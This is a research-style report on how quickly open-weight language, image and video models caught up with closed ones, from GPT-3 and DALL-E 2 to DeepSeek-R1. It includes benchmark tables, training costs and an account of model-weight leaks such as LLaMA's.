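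People could download BLOOM but not run it on a home computer. It needed a server with eight data-centre chips, which cost about $10 an hour to rent. Rethink Priorities calculated that a user could generate 150 million English words in a day this way for $240, compared with about $4,000 through OpenAI's API. For someone with a lot of text to produce and the skill to set up the server, BLOOM could be much cheaper than GPT-3, even if its text was slightly worse.

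In August 2022 Tsinghua University in Beijing announced GLM-130B, which works in English and Chinese. The start-up Zhipu AI paid for the computing power. According to its developers, the model beat GPT-3 by about 1 percentage point on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 4 points on LAMBADA, the last-word test that Leahy had also used, and 9 points on BIG-bench-lite, a selection of varied tasks. These figures may overstate the model's lead, because the developers had an incentive to highlight favourable results. But Cottier thought it was probably better than GPT-3 overall.

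The announcement described the weights as publicly available, but in October people still had to fill in an application form much like Meta's. By then there was a model anyone could download freely and a model that was probably better than GPT-3, but they were separate releases.

As of 15 November 2022, Rethink Priorities was 90% confident that nobody could freely download a model "uncontroversially better" than GPT-3. Meta's LLaMA outperformed GPT-3 in 2023.

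### The lag under each definition

For the general public, the most useful single figure is the 25 months between the GPT-3 paper and BLOOM, as long as a model that scores a couple of points lower counts as a match. The other definitions give these approximate lags, in months:

| What counts as the end | From the end of training (about October 2019) | From the paper (28 May 2020) | From the API (11 June 2020) |
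|---|---|---|---|
| A better model exists but is closed (Gopher, December 2020) | 14 | 7 | 6 |
| Approved researchers can download a near match (OPT-175B, May 2022) | 31 | 23 | 23 |
| Anyone can download a near match (BLOOM, July 2022) | 33 | 25 | 25 |
| Approved applicants can download a probably better model (GLM-130B, August 2022) | 34 | 26 | 26 |
| Anyone can download a clearly better model (none by 15 November 2022) | Over 36 | Over 29 | Over 29 |

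## How quickly did open image and video generators follow closed ones?

Open image generators followed closed ones much sooner than open language models followed GPT-3. In April 2022, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, a closed model that turns a written description into a picture. Less than five months later, on 22 August, Stable Diffusion became available for anyone to download and run on a home computer with a gaming graphics card. It was probably slightly worse than DALL-E 2, and an open model with an equal rating appeared after about eight months. Open video models took longer, overtaking OpenAI's Sora in public votes within about 17 months of its first demonstration.

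### DALL-E and its small imitations

OpenAI presented the original DALL-E in January 2021. It works much like GPT-3. One network turns a picture into a grid of codes from a fixed list, and a second network learns to predict those codes one by one from the caption. OpenAI never released the full trained model. As late as December 2023, *Probing Commonsense Reasoning Capability of Text-to-Image Generative Models via Non-visual Description* (2023) used an open imitation called minDALL-E instead.

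The imitations were much smaller than DALL-E, which had 12 billion weights. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* (2023) tested three of them, with 0.4, 1.3 and 2.6 billion weights. Human judges gave minDALL-E 0.92 out of 1 when the prompt named an object, but only 0.09 when the prompt described the object without naming it or saying what it looked like. A version of Stable Diffusion scored 0.47 on the second kind of prompt.

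A different design overtook DALL-E first. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to generate images with less computation and reported better results than DALL-E on a standard set of captioned photographs. In April 2022, Rombach and colleagues listed a text-to-image model with 1.45 billion weights as a free download. Open models therefore lagged behind the original DALL-E by at most about 15 months.

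### How latent diffusion saves work

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. During training, the program mixes a picture x with random noise ε to get a noisy picture xₜ, where t is the noise level. The network tries to predict the noise, and training reduces the average error:

error = ‖ε − prediction(xₜ, t)‖²

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, typically over 25 to 1,000 steps.

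Earlier diffusion models processed every pixel at every step. Training the most powerful ones often took hundreds of days of computing on a single chip, and generating 50,000 pictures took about five days. Much of this work was wasted because most of the data in a picture describes details too fine for people to notice.

Rombach and colleagues therefore compressed the pictures first. They trained an autoencoder, in which an encoder shrinks a picture to a small grid of numbers (the "latent") and a decoder turns the grid back into a picture. The diffusion model then learns to remove noise from the latents. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, and a mechanism called cross-attention lets each part of the latent draw on the relevant words. Once the noise is gone, the decoder produces the full picture in a single pass.

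In Stable Diffusion, a 512 × 512 image has three colour values per pixel, or 786,432 numbers in total. The encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8 and keeps four values per position, leaving 64 × 64 × 4, or 16,384. The repeated, compute-intensive part of the calculation therefore handles 48 times fewer numbers.

Rombach and colleagues also tested how much to compress images. Training was slow when they shrank each side by a factor of 2 or less, and a factor of 32 destroyed too much information. Factors from 4 to 16 gave a good balance. In a test of filling in missing parts of pictures, a factor of 4 cut the time for one pass through the data from 20.7 hours to 7.7, made generation at 512 × 512 pixels about five times as fast, and improved the results.

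### What Stable Diffusion cost to train and run

Robin Rombach, then at LMU Munich, and Patrick Esser of the video-software company Runway led the work on Stable Diffusion, and the start-up Stability AI provided the chips. Training took 150,000 chip-hours on 256 data-centre chips, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. That works out to about 24 days. Meta had used roughly four times as many chips to train OPT-175B.

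Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, put the market price of the computing time used to train Stable Diffusion at $600,000, according to The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000*. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 328*, cites about $300,000, also from Mostaque. The two figures work out at $4 and $2 per chip-hour, so they may reflect different prices for the same run.

Neither figure covers staff or data. The team also saved money by using a text encoder from CLIP, a model OpenAI had trained and published, and pictures from LAION-5B, a public dataset. Mostaque, a competitor of OpenAI, guessed that DALL-E 2 had needed about a million chip-hours, nearly seven times as many.

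The cost soon fell further. Clark reports that the start-up Mosaic worked out within months how to train a similar model for $160,000, and by May 2023 for under $50,000. *Stretching Each Dollar*, a later project published by Sony's AI division, trained a model with 1.16 billion weights for $1,890.

Stable Diffusion also needed only modest hardware. *Generated Faces in the Wild* (2022) reports that it has just under a billion weights, and it needs 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. A suitable gaming card could make a picture in a few seconds, whereas BLOOM, released a month earlier, needed a server with eight data-centre chips.

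ETCentric reported that Stability AI first gave Stable Diffusion's weights to just over a thousand approved researchers. Copies leaked before the public release later in August. The final licence allowed commercial use. Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that the crucial difference from DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing". The download included a filter for unwanted pictures, but users could adjust it.

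Meanwhile, OpenAI was still admitting DALL-E 2 users from a waiting list, which it dropped in September 2022. The open model was available to everyone about a month before DALL-E 2 was.

### Was Stable Diffusion as good as DALL-E 2?

Early comparisons of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion gave conflicting results. For *Human Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models on a Multi-Task Benchmark* (2022), 20 students gave 3,600 ratings to pictures from the two models. DALL-E 2 scored higher on drawing the right number of objects (65.7% to 54.4%) and on faces (81.7% to 70.2%), and the two were about equal on shapes. These results fit Stable Diffusion's model card, which lists problems with faces and with prompts such as a red cube on a blue sphere. In *TeTIm-Eval* (2022), however, about 180 people gave more than 5,000 answers and judged Stable Diffusion more accurate.

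A much larger set of votes favours DALL-E 2. Artificial Analysis holds blind votes on which of two pictures fits a prompt better and turns them into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated d points above another should win this share of votes:

share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* gives DALL-E 2 a rating of 542 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in October 2022, a rating of 455, so DALL-E 2 should win about 62% of direct comparisons between them. Stable Diffusion 2.1, released in December 2022, has a rating of 548, which is within the margin of error of DALL-E 2's.

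Stable Diffusion's first public version was therefore a usable substitute for DALL-E 2 less than five months after DALL-E 2 was announced. It took about eight months for an open model to match DALL-E 2 on this test. The comparison is uncertain partly because OpenAI may have changed DALL-E 2 between its announcement and these tests.

### A different design, published first

Stable Diffusion was not a replication of DALL-E 2. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, describe how OpenAI's model works in two stages. A network called the prior reads the caption y and produces a CLIP embedding z, a list of numbers that summarises what the picture should show. A diffusion model, the decoder, then draws a picture x that fits z:

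p(x | y) = p(z | y) × p(x | z, y)

The decoder makes a 64 × 64 pixel image, which two more diffusion models enlarge to 256 × 256 and then 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. All three models work on pixels. Stable Diffusion has no prior and does its diffusion in the compressed space.

The latent diffusion paper also came out in December 2021, four months before DALL-E 2. Ramesh and colleagues borrowed from it for DALL-E 2, training the models that enlarge images on small random crops to save computation. The academics were already close to OpenAI by then. On one standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, their model scored 12.63, while GLIDE, OpenAI's predecessor to DALL-E 2, scored 12.24 with about four times as many weights.

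Stable Diffusion also drew on closed models. Its team took the idea of using a fixed, ready-made text encoder from Google's paper on its closed model Imagen, and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits insights from both Imagen and DALL-E 2. But the team developed the central method itself, so the gap of under five months shows how close two parallel projects were and is a poor estimate of how long DALL-E 2 took to copy.

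Imagen is a better case for estimating the lag. Google described it in May 2022. *Image Generation Models* (2026) calls its design simpler than DALL-E 2's and says it relies on T5-XXL, a very large language model, to encode the prompt. Google had already published T5-XXL, so outsiders did not have to train that part. In April 2023, 11 months after Google described Imagen, a research group at Stability AI released DeepFloyd IF, which used the same text encoder and a similar chain of pixel-based models.

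DeepFloyd IF closely copied Imagen's design, but it is harder to tell how their quality compares because Google kept Imagen's weights private. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* found that the largest of DeepFloyd IF's three versions, with 4.3 billion weights, tended to do best with human judges. It also found that DeepFloyd IF seemed to handle prompts in Hindi, which DALL-E 2 struggled with.

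### Image models from DALL-E 3 to late 2026

The same Artificial Analysis ratings make it possible to measure later lags. For each closed model, this table gives the first open-weight model on the leaderboard with at least the same rating:

| Closed model | Date | Rating | First open match | Date | Rating | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | 542 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | December 2022 | 548 | 8 |
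| DALL-E 3 | September 2023 | 776 | Playground v2.5 | February 2024 | 776 | 5 |
| Midjourney v6 | December 2023 | 874 | Infinity 8B | February 2025 | 874 | 14 |
| GPT Image 1 | April 2025 | 1010 | Ideogram 4.0 (Quality) | June 2026 | 1011 | 14 |

The last lag depends heavily on how close a score must be to count as catching up. FLUX.2 [dev], an open model from the German company Black Forest Labs, came within ten points of GPT Image 1 after only seven months. The leaderboard may also omit open models that reached these levels earlier.

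The best open model released up to September 2026 was Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, with a rating of 1035. The best closed model, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, had a rating of 1195 and should win about 72% of direct comparisons against it. The first closed model to exceed Qwen-Image-2.1's rating was Google's Nano Banana Pro in November 2025, so Qwen-Image-2.1 was about ten months behind when it came out. Alibaba also had a better model, Qwen-Image-3.0, but kept it closed.

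Votes on Arena (2026) show the same pattern. On 29 November, Qwen-Image-2.1 was again the best open model for art prompts, with 86% of the leader's score. That percentage understates the gap, because Elo ratings have no natural zero. The leader is about 200 points ahead, so it should win roughly three-quarters of the votes between the two models.

### Sora and open video models

OpenAI first showed Sora, which generates video from text, in February 2024. Outsiders could watch clips OpenAI had chosen but could not try their own prompts until the public release in December. That same month, 10 months after Sora's first clips, the Chinese company Tencent released an open model, HunyuanVideo. Alibaba released another, Wan 2.1, in February 2025, 12 months after Sora's first clips.

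HunyuanVideo and Wan were not shown to match those hand-picked clips on either date. The clips ran for up to a minute, while the two models normally generated about five seconds of video.

Blind votes are a fairer test, though they only cover a version of Sora that could take new prompts. On 1 December 2026, Arena ranked the open models HunyuanVideo 1.5 and Wan 2.2 41st and 45th out of 51 video models, ahead of Sora at 48th. Wan 2.2 came out in July 2025, a lag of 17 months from Sora's first demonstration or seven from its public release. Mochi 1, an open model from October 2024, ranked last. These are only ranks, so the difference between Wan 2.2 and Sora may be small.

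By then Sora was far below the frontier, and the best open video model had nearly caught up with the leaders. In May 2026, the best open model for video with sound was LTX-2.3 Fast, rated 976 on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. The two leading closed models were rated 1,211, enough to win about 79% of votes against it. In July, the Chinese company MiniMax released an open model, H3. It scored 1,184 on Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, which tests how well models animate a still picture. The top closed model, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, scored 1,191. The difference is within the margin of error, and Seedance was only four months older.

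H3 was further behind at generating video from text alone. On 1 December, Arena ranked it 11th with 1,456 points. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash had 1,541, so it should win about 62% of votes between the two.

Most other open video models remained far behind. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, H3 scored 1159, followed by 1124 for Pika H3 Flex, whose name suggests it builds on H3. The next model, LTX-2.5 Fast, scored 939. Alibaba, whose Wan 2.2 had overtaken Sora, kept the weights of its newer Wan 3.0 private, so the small gap in late 2026 depended largely on MiniMax's decision to publish one model.

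## Which models became public through leaks, and which were released on purpose?

MiniMax chose to publish its video model. Meta's language model LLaMA leaked in March 2023, when someone posted the weights online a week after Meta began offering them to approved researchers. The leak probably gave the public a model of that quality two to four and a half months sooner than it would otherwise have had one. Most other known leaks sped up access by less, often because the developer was about to publish the model anyway.

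### LLaMA's first week

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in *Introducing LLaMA*. It came in four sizes, with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. As with OPT-175B, researchers had to apply for the weights, and the licence allowed only non-commercial research.

On 3 March, a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a torrent of the weights. People who download a torrent also share pieces of the file with others, so there is no central copy to delete. According to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, the engineer Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones and found that they matched.

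The person who made the torrent had accidentally included the download link that Meta had sent them. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts on GitHub as shawwn, found the link among the files and publicised it. Meta disabled it within two hours. Presser then took 90 minutes to copy the weights to an online storage service that doesn't charge for downloads.

Presser thought the leaker was an approved applicant, not a Meta employee, and that Meta could identify the person from the link. Meta did not answer The Verge's questions about the leak's origin.

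### A smaller model than GPT-3, trained for longer

Meta reported that the version with 13 billion weights beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, although GPT-3 is more than 13 times as large. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, give these scores, in per cent:

| Test | GPT-3 | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-65B | PaLM (540 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 60.5 | 78.1 | 85.3 | 88.0 |
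| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.0 | 80.1 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| HellaSwag (sensible endings) | 78.9 | 79.2 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| WinoGrande (what a word refers to) | 70.2 | 73.0 | 77.0 | 81.1 |
| ARC, easy (school science) | 68.8 | 74.8 | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| ARC, challenge | 51.4 | 52.7 | 56.0 | 53.0 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 57.6 | 56.4 | 60.2 | 53.4 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 43.9 | 46.9 | 63.4 | 69.3 |

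LLaMA-13B beats GPT-3 on six of these eight tests. The differences are small except on BoolQ, where it leads by almost 18 points. The GPT-3 scores on the common-sense tests come from OpenAI's 2020 paper, and by 2023 OpenAI was selling better versions. So the claim is fair for the original GPT-3, which OPT-175B and BLOOM had only roughly matched.

LLaMA-13B makes up for its size with more training text. Meta trained it on 1 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3. By the approximation C = 6 × N × D, this took

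6 × 13 billion × 1 trillion = 7.8 × 10²² operations

or about a quarter of the computation that went into GPT-3. Touvron and colleagues were following earlier work by DeepMind, which had found that, for a fixed amount of computation, a smaller model trained on more text often does better. They went further in that direction than DeepMind recommended, because a small model is also cheaper to run after training. All the training text came from public sources.

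Many of the first people to try the leaked model thought it was bad. Presser blamed the settings in Meta's example code. A language model gives each possible next token a score z, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token) ∝ exp(z / T)

T is the temperature. A high temperature makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often, so the text wanders. Presser lowered it slightly, restricted the choice to the most likely tokens and added a penalty for repetition. With these settings, Presser thought the model felt very close to the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold. This was one user's impression, but it shows how easily people can underrate a model they have just downloaded.

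### Meta's response

Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement to Vice, it acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*).

Meta also tried to have the copies removed. On Hugging Face, osanseviero announced in *Legal issue(s)* that Meta had requested a takedown, and invited both sides to explain themselves in public. On 20 March, a company acting for Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about Presser's project llama-dl, which helped people download the weights (Meta, 2023). Because most copies of the project appeared to infringe in the same way, GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

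By then the torrent was 17 days old, and someone had proposed adding its link to Meta's GitHub page. The takedowns made the weights harder to find on well-known sites but could not remove copies that people had already downloaded. Their legal basis was also uncertain, because copyright may not protect numbers set by a training program.

### What outsiders built in the first weeks

The Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on a laptop, on 10 March, a week after the torrent. It relies on quantization, which means storing each weight less precisely. The program divides the weights into small groups and gives each group a scale s. It then replaces each weight w with a whole number q:

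q = round(w / s), so that w ≈ s × q

With 4 bits per weight, q can take only 16 values. The 13-billion-weight model takes up 26 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight. At 4 bits it would take up 6.5 gigabytes, but in practice it takes up just under 8, partly because the file also stores the scales. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) describes running that version on a laptop on 11 March, having expected to wait a few more years for a model of GPT-3's class on a personal machine.

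Other people soon got the smallest version running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap miniature computer, and on a Pixel 6 phone. The first attempts took about 10 seconds per token on the Raspberry Pi and about 26 on the phone, far too slow for normal use.

LLaMA still only continued text and did not reliably follow instructions. On 13 March, Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre, announced Alpaca, a version that did. The team started with 175 instructions and answers written by people and had text-davinci-003, a closed OpenAI model, generate 52,000 more for less than $500. Training LLaMA-7B on the generated examples took three hours on eight data-centre chips and cost less than $100.

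Five of Alpaca's student authors compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca, which cost $600 to make, won 90 comparisons and lost 89. With so few comparisons, its true share of wins could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 58%, and the test didn't cover every skill.

Hobbyists could soon do similar training at home with a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. If a layer's weights form a square table W with d rows and d columns, LoRA uses

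W′ = W + B × A

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. In LLaMA-7B, d is 4,096. If r is 8, the two small tables contain 65,536 numbers, compared with almost 17 million in W, so the program has to train 256 times fewer numbers. People could also share the correction without sharing Meta's weights. According to SemiAnalysis' *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, a project called alpaca-lora could train LLaMA in this way within hours on one gaming graphics card.

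SemiAnalysis had obtained an internal memo by a Google researcher, who argued that open developers were overtaking Google and OpenAI. The memo called the best LLaMA derivatives "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". Later tests did not support this. In June 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) ranked chat models on MT-bench, a set of questions with answers scored out of 10:

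| Model | MT-bench | MMLU | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.99 | 86.4 | Closed |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.94 | 70.0 | Closed |
| Claude 1 | 7.90 | 75.6 | Closed |
| Vicuna-33B | 7.12 | 59.2 | LLaMA derivative |
| WizardLM-30B | 7.01 | 58.7 | LLaMA derivative |
| Guanaco-65B | 6.41 | 62.1 | LLaMA derivative |

The derivatives were decent at conversation but had much less knowledge than the closed models. The gap was largest on MMLU, where a few hundred dollars of extra training had done little to close it.

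Research like Stanford's Alpaca could have happened without the leak, because university teams could apply to Meta for LLaMA's weights. The Stanford researchers thanked Meta for releasing the model. The torrent extended access to everyone who wouldn't have qualified or didn't want to wait, including the hobbyists who were trying LLaMA on laptops and phones.

### Two senators' complaint

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the US Senate's subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg on 6 June 2023 that Meta should have foreseen the leak (US Senate, 2023). They thought the company had failed to carry out "any meaningful risk assessment". They asked how many researchers had received the weights, how Meta had chosen them and whether it had considered offering an API instead.

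The senators illustrated the danger with a request for a message in which someone pretends to be a person's son and asks for money. ChatGPT refused to write it, but LLaMA complied. The difference mattered for anyone who wanted to commit fraud, but it didn't show that Meta had removed a safeguard, because LLaMA had never been trained to refuse requests.

They offered little evidence of actual harm. They mentioned people who used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Alpaca's public demo, which Stanford had taken down after it gave false and troubling answers. In March, the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had written that the predicted wave of malicious use of language models seemed to have no documented cases, but they wrote this within days of the leak, too early to settle the matter for LLaMA.

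### How much time did the leak gain?

On 18 July 2023, 137 days after the torrent, Meta (2023) published Llama 2, a successor that anyone could use for research and most companies could use commercially. It included versions trained for conversation.

The leak's effect depends on when the public would otherwise have had something as good. Two open models from other developers arrived before Llama 2. The start-up Mosaic released MPT-7B on 5 May, as Willison (2023) noted that day. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi opened the weights of Falcon-40B on 25 May, according to Gulf Business. This gives three estimates:

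| Leaked model | Comparable model released on purpose | Days after the torrent | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | MPT-7B | 63 | 2 |
| LLaMA-13B | Falcon-40B | 83 | 3 |
| LLaMA-65B | Llama 2 70B | 137 | 4.5 |

The first row is the least certain. In Databricks' *Introducing MPT-7B*, the Mosaic team reported that its model and LLaMA-7B each had the top score on 6 of 12 tasks. But on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, MPT-7B scored only 26.8% in the tests for *Llama 2* (2023), while Touvron and colleagues had reported 35.1% for LLaMA-7B. A user who needed a model with general knowledge would have had to wait longer than two months.

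The other two rows depend on how MMLU was scored. At the end of May, *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (TII, 2023) announced that Falcon ranked first on Hugging Face's leaderboard and outperformed LLaMA. If that was right, the leak made even the largest LLaMA's level of performance public less than three months early. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* then examined why LLaMA scored so much lower on the leaderboard than in Meta's paper.

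The leaderboard's software compared how probable the model found the full text of each of the four answers. The test's original software compared only the letters A, B, C and D. A third program, from Stanford, required the right letter to be the model's most probable next token. Hugging Face ran all three:

| Model | Full answers | Original method | Stanford's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 48.8 | 63.6 | 63.7 |
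| Falcon-40B | 52.7 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 37.7 | 47.0 | 47.1 |

Falcon beats LLaMA-13B under every scoring method, but it beats LLaMA-65B only when the program compares full answers. Hugging Face changed its leaderboard to match the original method. Under that method, no model deliberately released to the public matched LLaMA-65B until Llama 2, whose largest version scored about five points higher.

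These estimates assume that the other releases would have happened on the same dates without the leak. That is plausible for MPT-7B, which Mosaic trained from scratch in nine and a half days for about $200,000. Some of its data came from a project to recreate LLaMA's training text, but that project could work from Meta's published description without the leaked weights.

The leak's effect on Llama 2 is harder to judge. Before the leak, Meta's researchers wrote in the conclusion of *LLaMA* that they planned to release larger models, but they could have meant only to approved applicants. If enthusiasm for the leaked model helped persuade Meta to open the next one, the leak brought public access forward by more than four and a half months. The Google memo suggested a motive, describing Meta as the "one clear winner" because so many people were improving its design for free.

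Companies gained almost nothing from the leak, because LLaMA's licence still prohibited commercial use and a business that ignored it risked a lawsuit. Companies could instead build on MPT-7B, Falcon and Llama 2.

### Three questions for telling leaks from releases

Other cases are less clear than LLaMA's, and people often call any unexpected publication a leak. Three questions help to sort them:

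1. Who had the right to release the weights?
2. Did they agree to this release?
3. Were the weights going to be published anyway?

A model was leaked if it became public without the rights holder's agreement. Whether the holder planned to release it more widely doesn't change that, but it largely determines how much sooner the public got the model. LLaMA was leaked, since Meta held the rights and did not agree, but Meta's plans for wider release are unknown.

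The video-software company Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022. Stability AI, which had paid for the computing power, asked Hugging Face to take the model down, then withdrew the request. Runway argued that its own researchers and those at LMU Munich had created the model. Patrick Esser of Runway was one of its two lead developers, and Stability AI did not pursue its objection, so this is best classed as a release by one of the original developers. Stability AI had only been delaying publication, and it released Stable Diffusion 2.0 about five weeks later, so Runway's decision probably gave the public access a month earlier at most.

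That same month, intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories and generating anime-style pictures, and the company's new image model soon circulated as a torrent. NovelAI had shown no sign of planning to publish the model, so there is no planned release date to compare with the leak. The model was a version of Stable Diffusion with further training, so the leak exposed NovelAI's improvements to a model that was already public.

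In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a language model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy of an old Mistral model, built on Llama 2. Mistral did not insist on its removal, but Miqu still counts as a leak because Mistral had not agreed to its release. Mistral published a stronger model, Mixtral 8x22B, in April, so the leak gave the public a model of Miqu's quality at most about two and a half months early.

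Developers sometimes release a model on purpose and then withdraw it. Microsoft researchers published the language model WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and removed it within about a day because they had missed a required test for toxic output. Users had already copied it under a permissive licence. As with VibeVoice the following year, Microsoft had released the weights itself, so the surviving copies did not come from a leak.

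Three other models leaked shortly before their developers released them publicly anyway. Copies of the first Stable Diffusion leaked from its group of approved researchers in August 2022, less than two weeks before the public release. A test version of its successor, SDXL, leaked the same way in the summer of 2023, a few weeks before the finished model came out. Llama 3.1 405B appeared online about a day before Meta launched it in July 2024.

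| Case | Route | Months gained | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Leak from approved researchers | Under 0.5 | High |
| NovelAI, October 2022 | Theft by intruders | Unknown | High for the route |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, October 2022 | Release by a co-developer, disputed | About 1 at most | Low |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Leak, probably by an approved applicant | 2–4.5 | High for the route, medium for the months |
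| SDXL test version, summer 2023 | Leak from approved researchers | About 1 at most | Medium |
| Miqu, January 2024 | Leak by a customer's employee | About 2.5 at most | High for the route, low for the months |
| WizardLM-2, April 2024 | Release by the developer, then withdrawn | None from a leak | High for the route |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Leak before launch | Under 0.1 | Medium |

The table includes only cases in which weights became public. It leaves out the leaked Google memo, which contained one employee's opinions and no model. NovelAI's leak included source code as well as weights, and the code helped people use the stolen model properly. Meta had already published LLaMA's code, so only the weights were missing. Distillation is neither a leak nor a release, because a developer who trains on another model's answers never obtains that model's weights.

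### Has a leak exposed the best closed model of its day?

None of these cases gave the public a model that matched the best closed ones. LLaMA-65B beat PaLM on most of the common-sense tests, but on MMLU it trailed PaLM by six points and DeepMind's closed model Chinchilla by four. GPT-4, which OpenAI released 11 days after the LLaMA torrent appeared, scored 23 points higher than LLaMA on MMLU. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* described LLaMA as the most powerful language model now available to the public, but that compares it only with other public models.

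Mensch described Miqu as an old model, and it was well behind GPT-4. Llama 3.1 405B was closer to the frontier than any other leaked language model in the table, about a point behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Epoch AI's index. But Meta was about to release it publicly. NovelAI's generator may have been the best of its time for anime pictures, so it comes closest to being an exception.

This pattern exists partly because most of these leaks came from people outside the company who had been given a copy, and developers do not normally give outsiders the weights of their most valuable models. To get those, someone would have to break into the company, as NovelAI's intruders did, or work there.

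None of the leaks in the table dates from 2025 or 2026. But public cases are an incomplete count of thefts, because a government or criminal group that stole weights for its own use would have no reason to post them.

### When many people hold the weights

Each approved applicant adds another chance of a leak. If n people hold a copy, and each independently has a probability p of making it public, then the probability of at least one leak is

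1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a model, the chance of a leak would be about 10% with 100 recipients and 63% with 1,000, roughly the number who received Stable Diffusion early. Meta had received more than 100,000 requests for LLaMA by July 2023. It did not say how many it approved, but if it had approved 5%, the chance of a leak would have been over 99%.

The figure of one recipient in 1,000 is only illustrative, and p varies from model to model. A model that runs on a laptop is more tempting to share than OPT-175B, which needed several data-centre chips. Developers can also make leaking riskier, which may deter people but cannot undo a leak. Meta could have identified the leaker through its personal download links, and Mistral had put a hidden mark in the copy that became Miqu.

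After a leak, the licence still restrains companies and universities that want to obey the law, but it does little to restrain anonymous individuals, who usually worry developers most. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA had ended up "in the worst place of all", still relatively closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it.

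Stella Biderman, who directed EleutherAI, worried that the leak would discourage later gated releases. Biderman told The Verge that companies would find it harder to share their models at all if they could not trust academics to keep to the terms.

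## How far behind have open models been since GPT-4?

In January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released the first version of o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that could reason through hard problems much as o1 did. No known leak has given the public the best closed language model of its day, but R1's deliberate release came close. Since then, most measurements have put the best open language models between two and ten months behind the best closed ones. Evaluators use different tests and rules for deciding when an open model has caught up, and they disagree about whether the lag is growing or shrinking.

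### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 on 5 December. Earlier models such as GPT-4o usually started answering immediately. OpenAI trained o1 to write a long stretch of reasoning first, in which it could try an approach, find a mistake and start again. This helped most in mathematics and programming. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, while GPT-4o solved 12%. After o1-preview, the best score on Epoch AI's general index of capability rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning.

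In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about a year behind closed ones. By that estimate, an open model would match o1 in late 2025, but DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME and the full o1 scored 79.2%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 scored 75.7%.

The lag depends on which versions of the two models are compared:

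| Closed model | Open model | Evidence for a match | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, 5 December 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek's AIME result | 46 |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 | Artificial Analysis' Progress Index | 130 |
| o1, counted from 12 September 2024 | Updated R1, 28 May 2025 | SemiAnalysis' average of reasoning tests | 258 |

The 130-day figure is Raschka's. *How far behind are open models?* gives the same interval, 4.3 months, because R1 reached several benchmark scores that o1-preview had reached first. SemiAnalysis found that the January version of R1 was still 12.1 points behind on its average, and that only the May version closed the gap. On Epoch AI's index, even the May version scored slightly below o1 (142.19 against 142.83), but the difference is far smaller than the margin of error.

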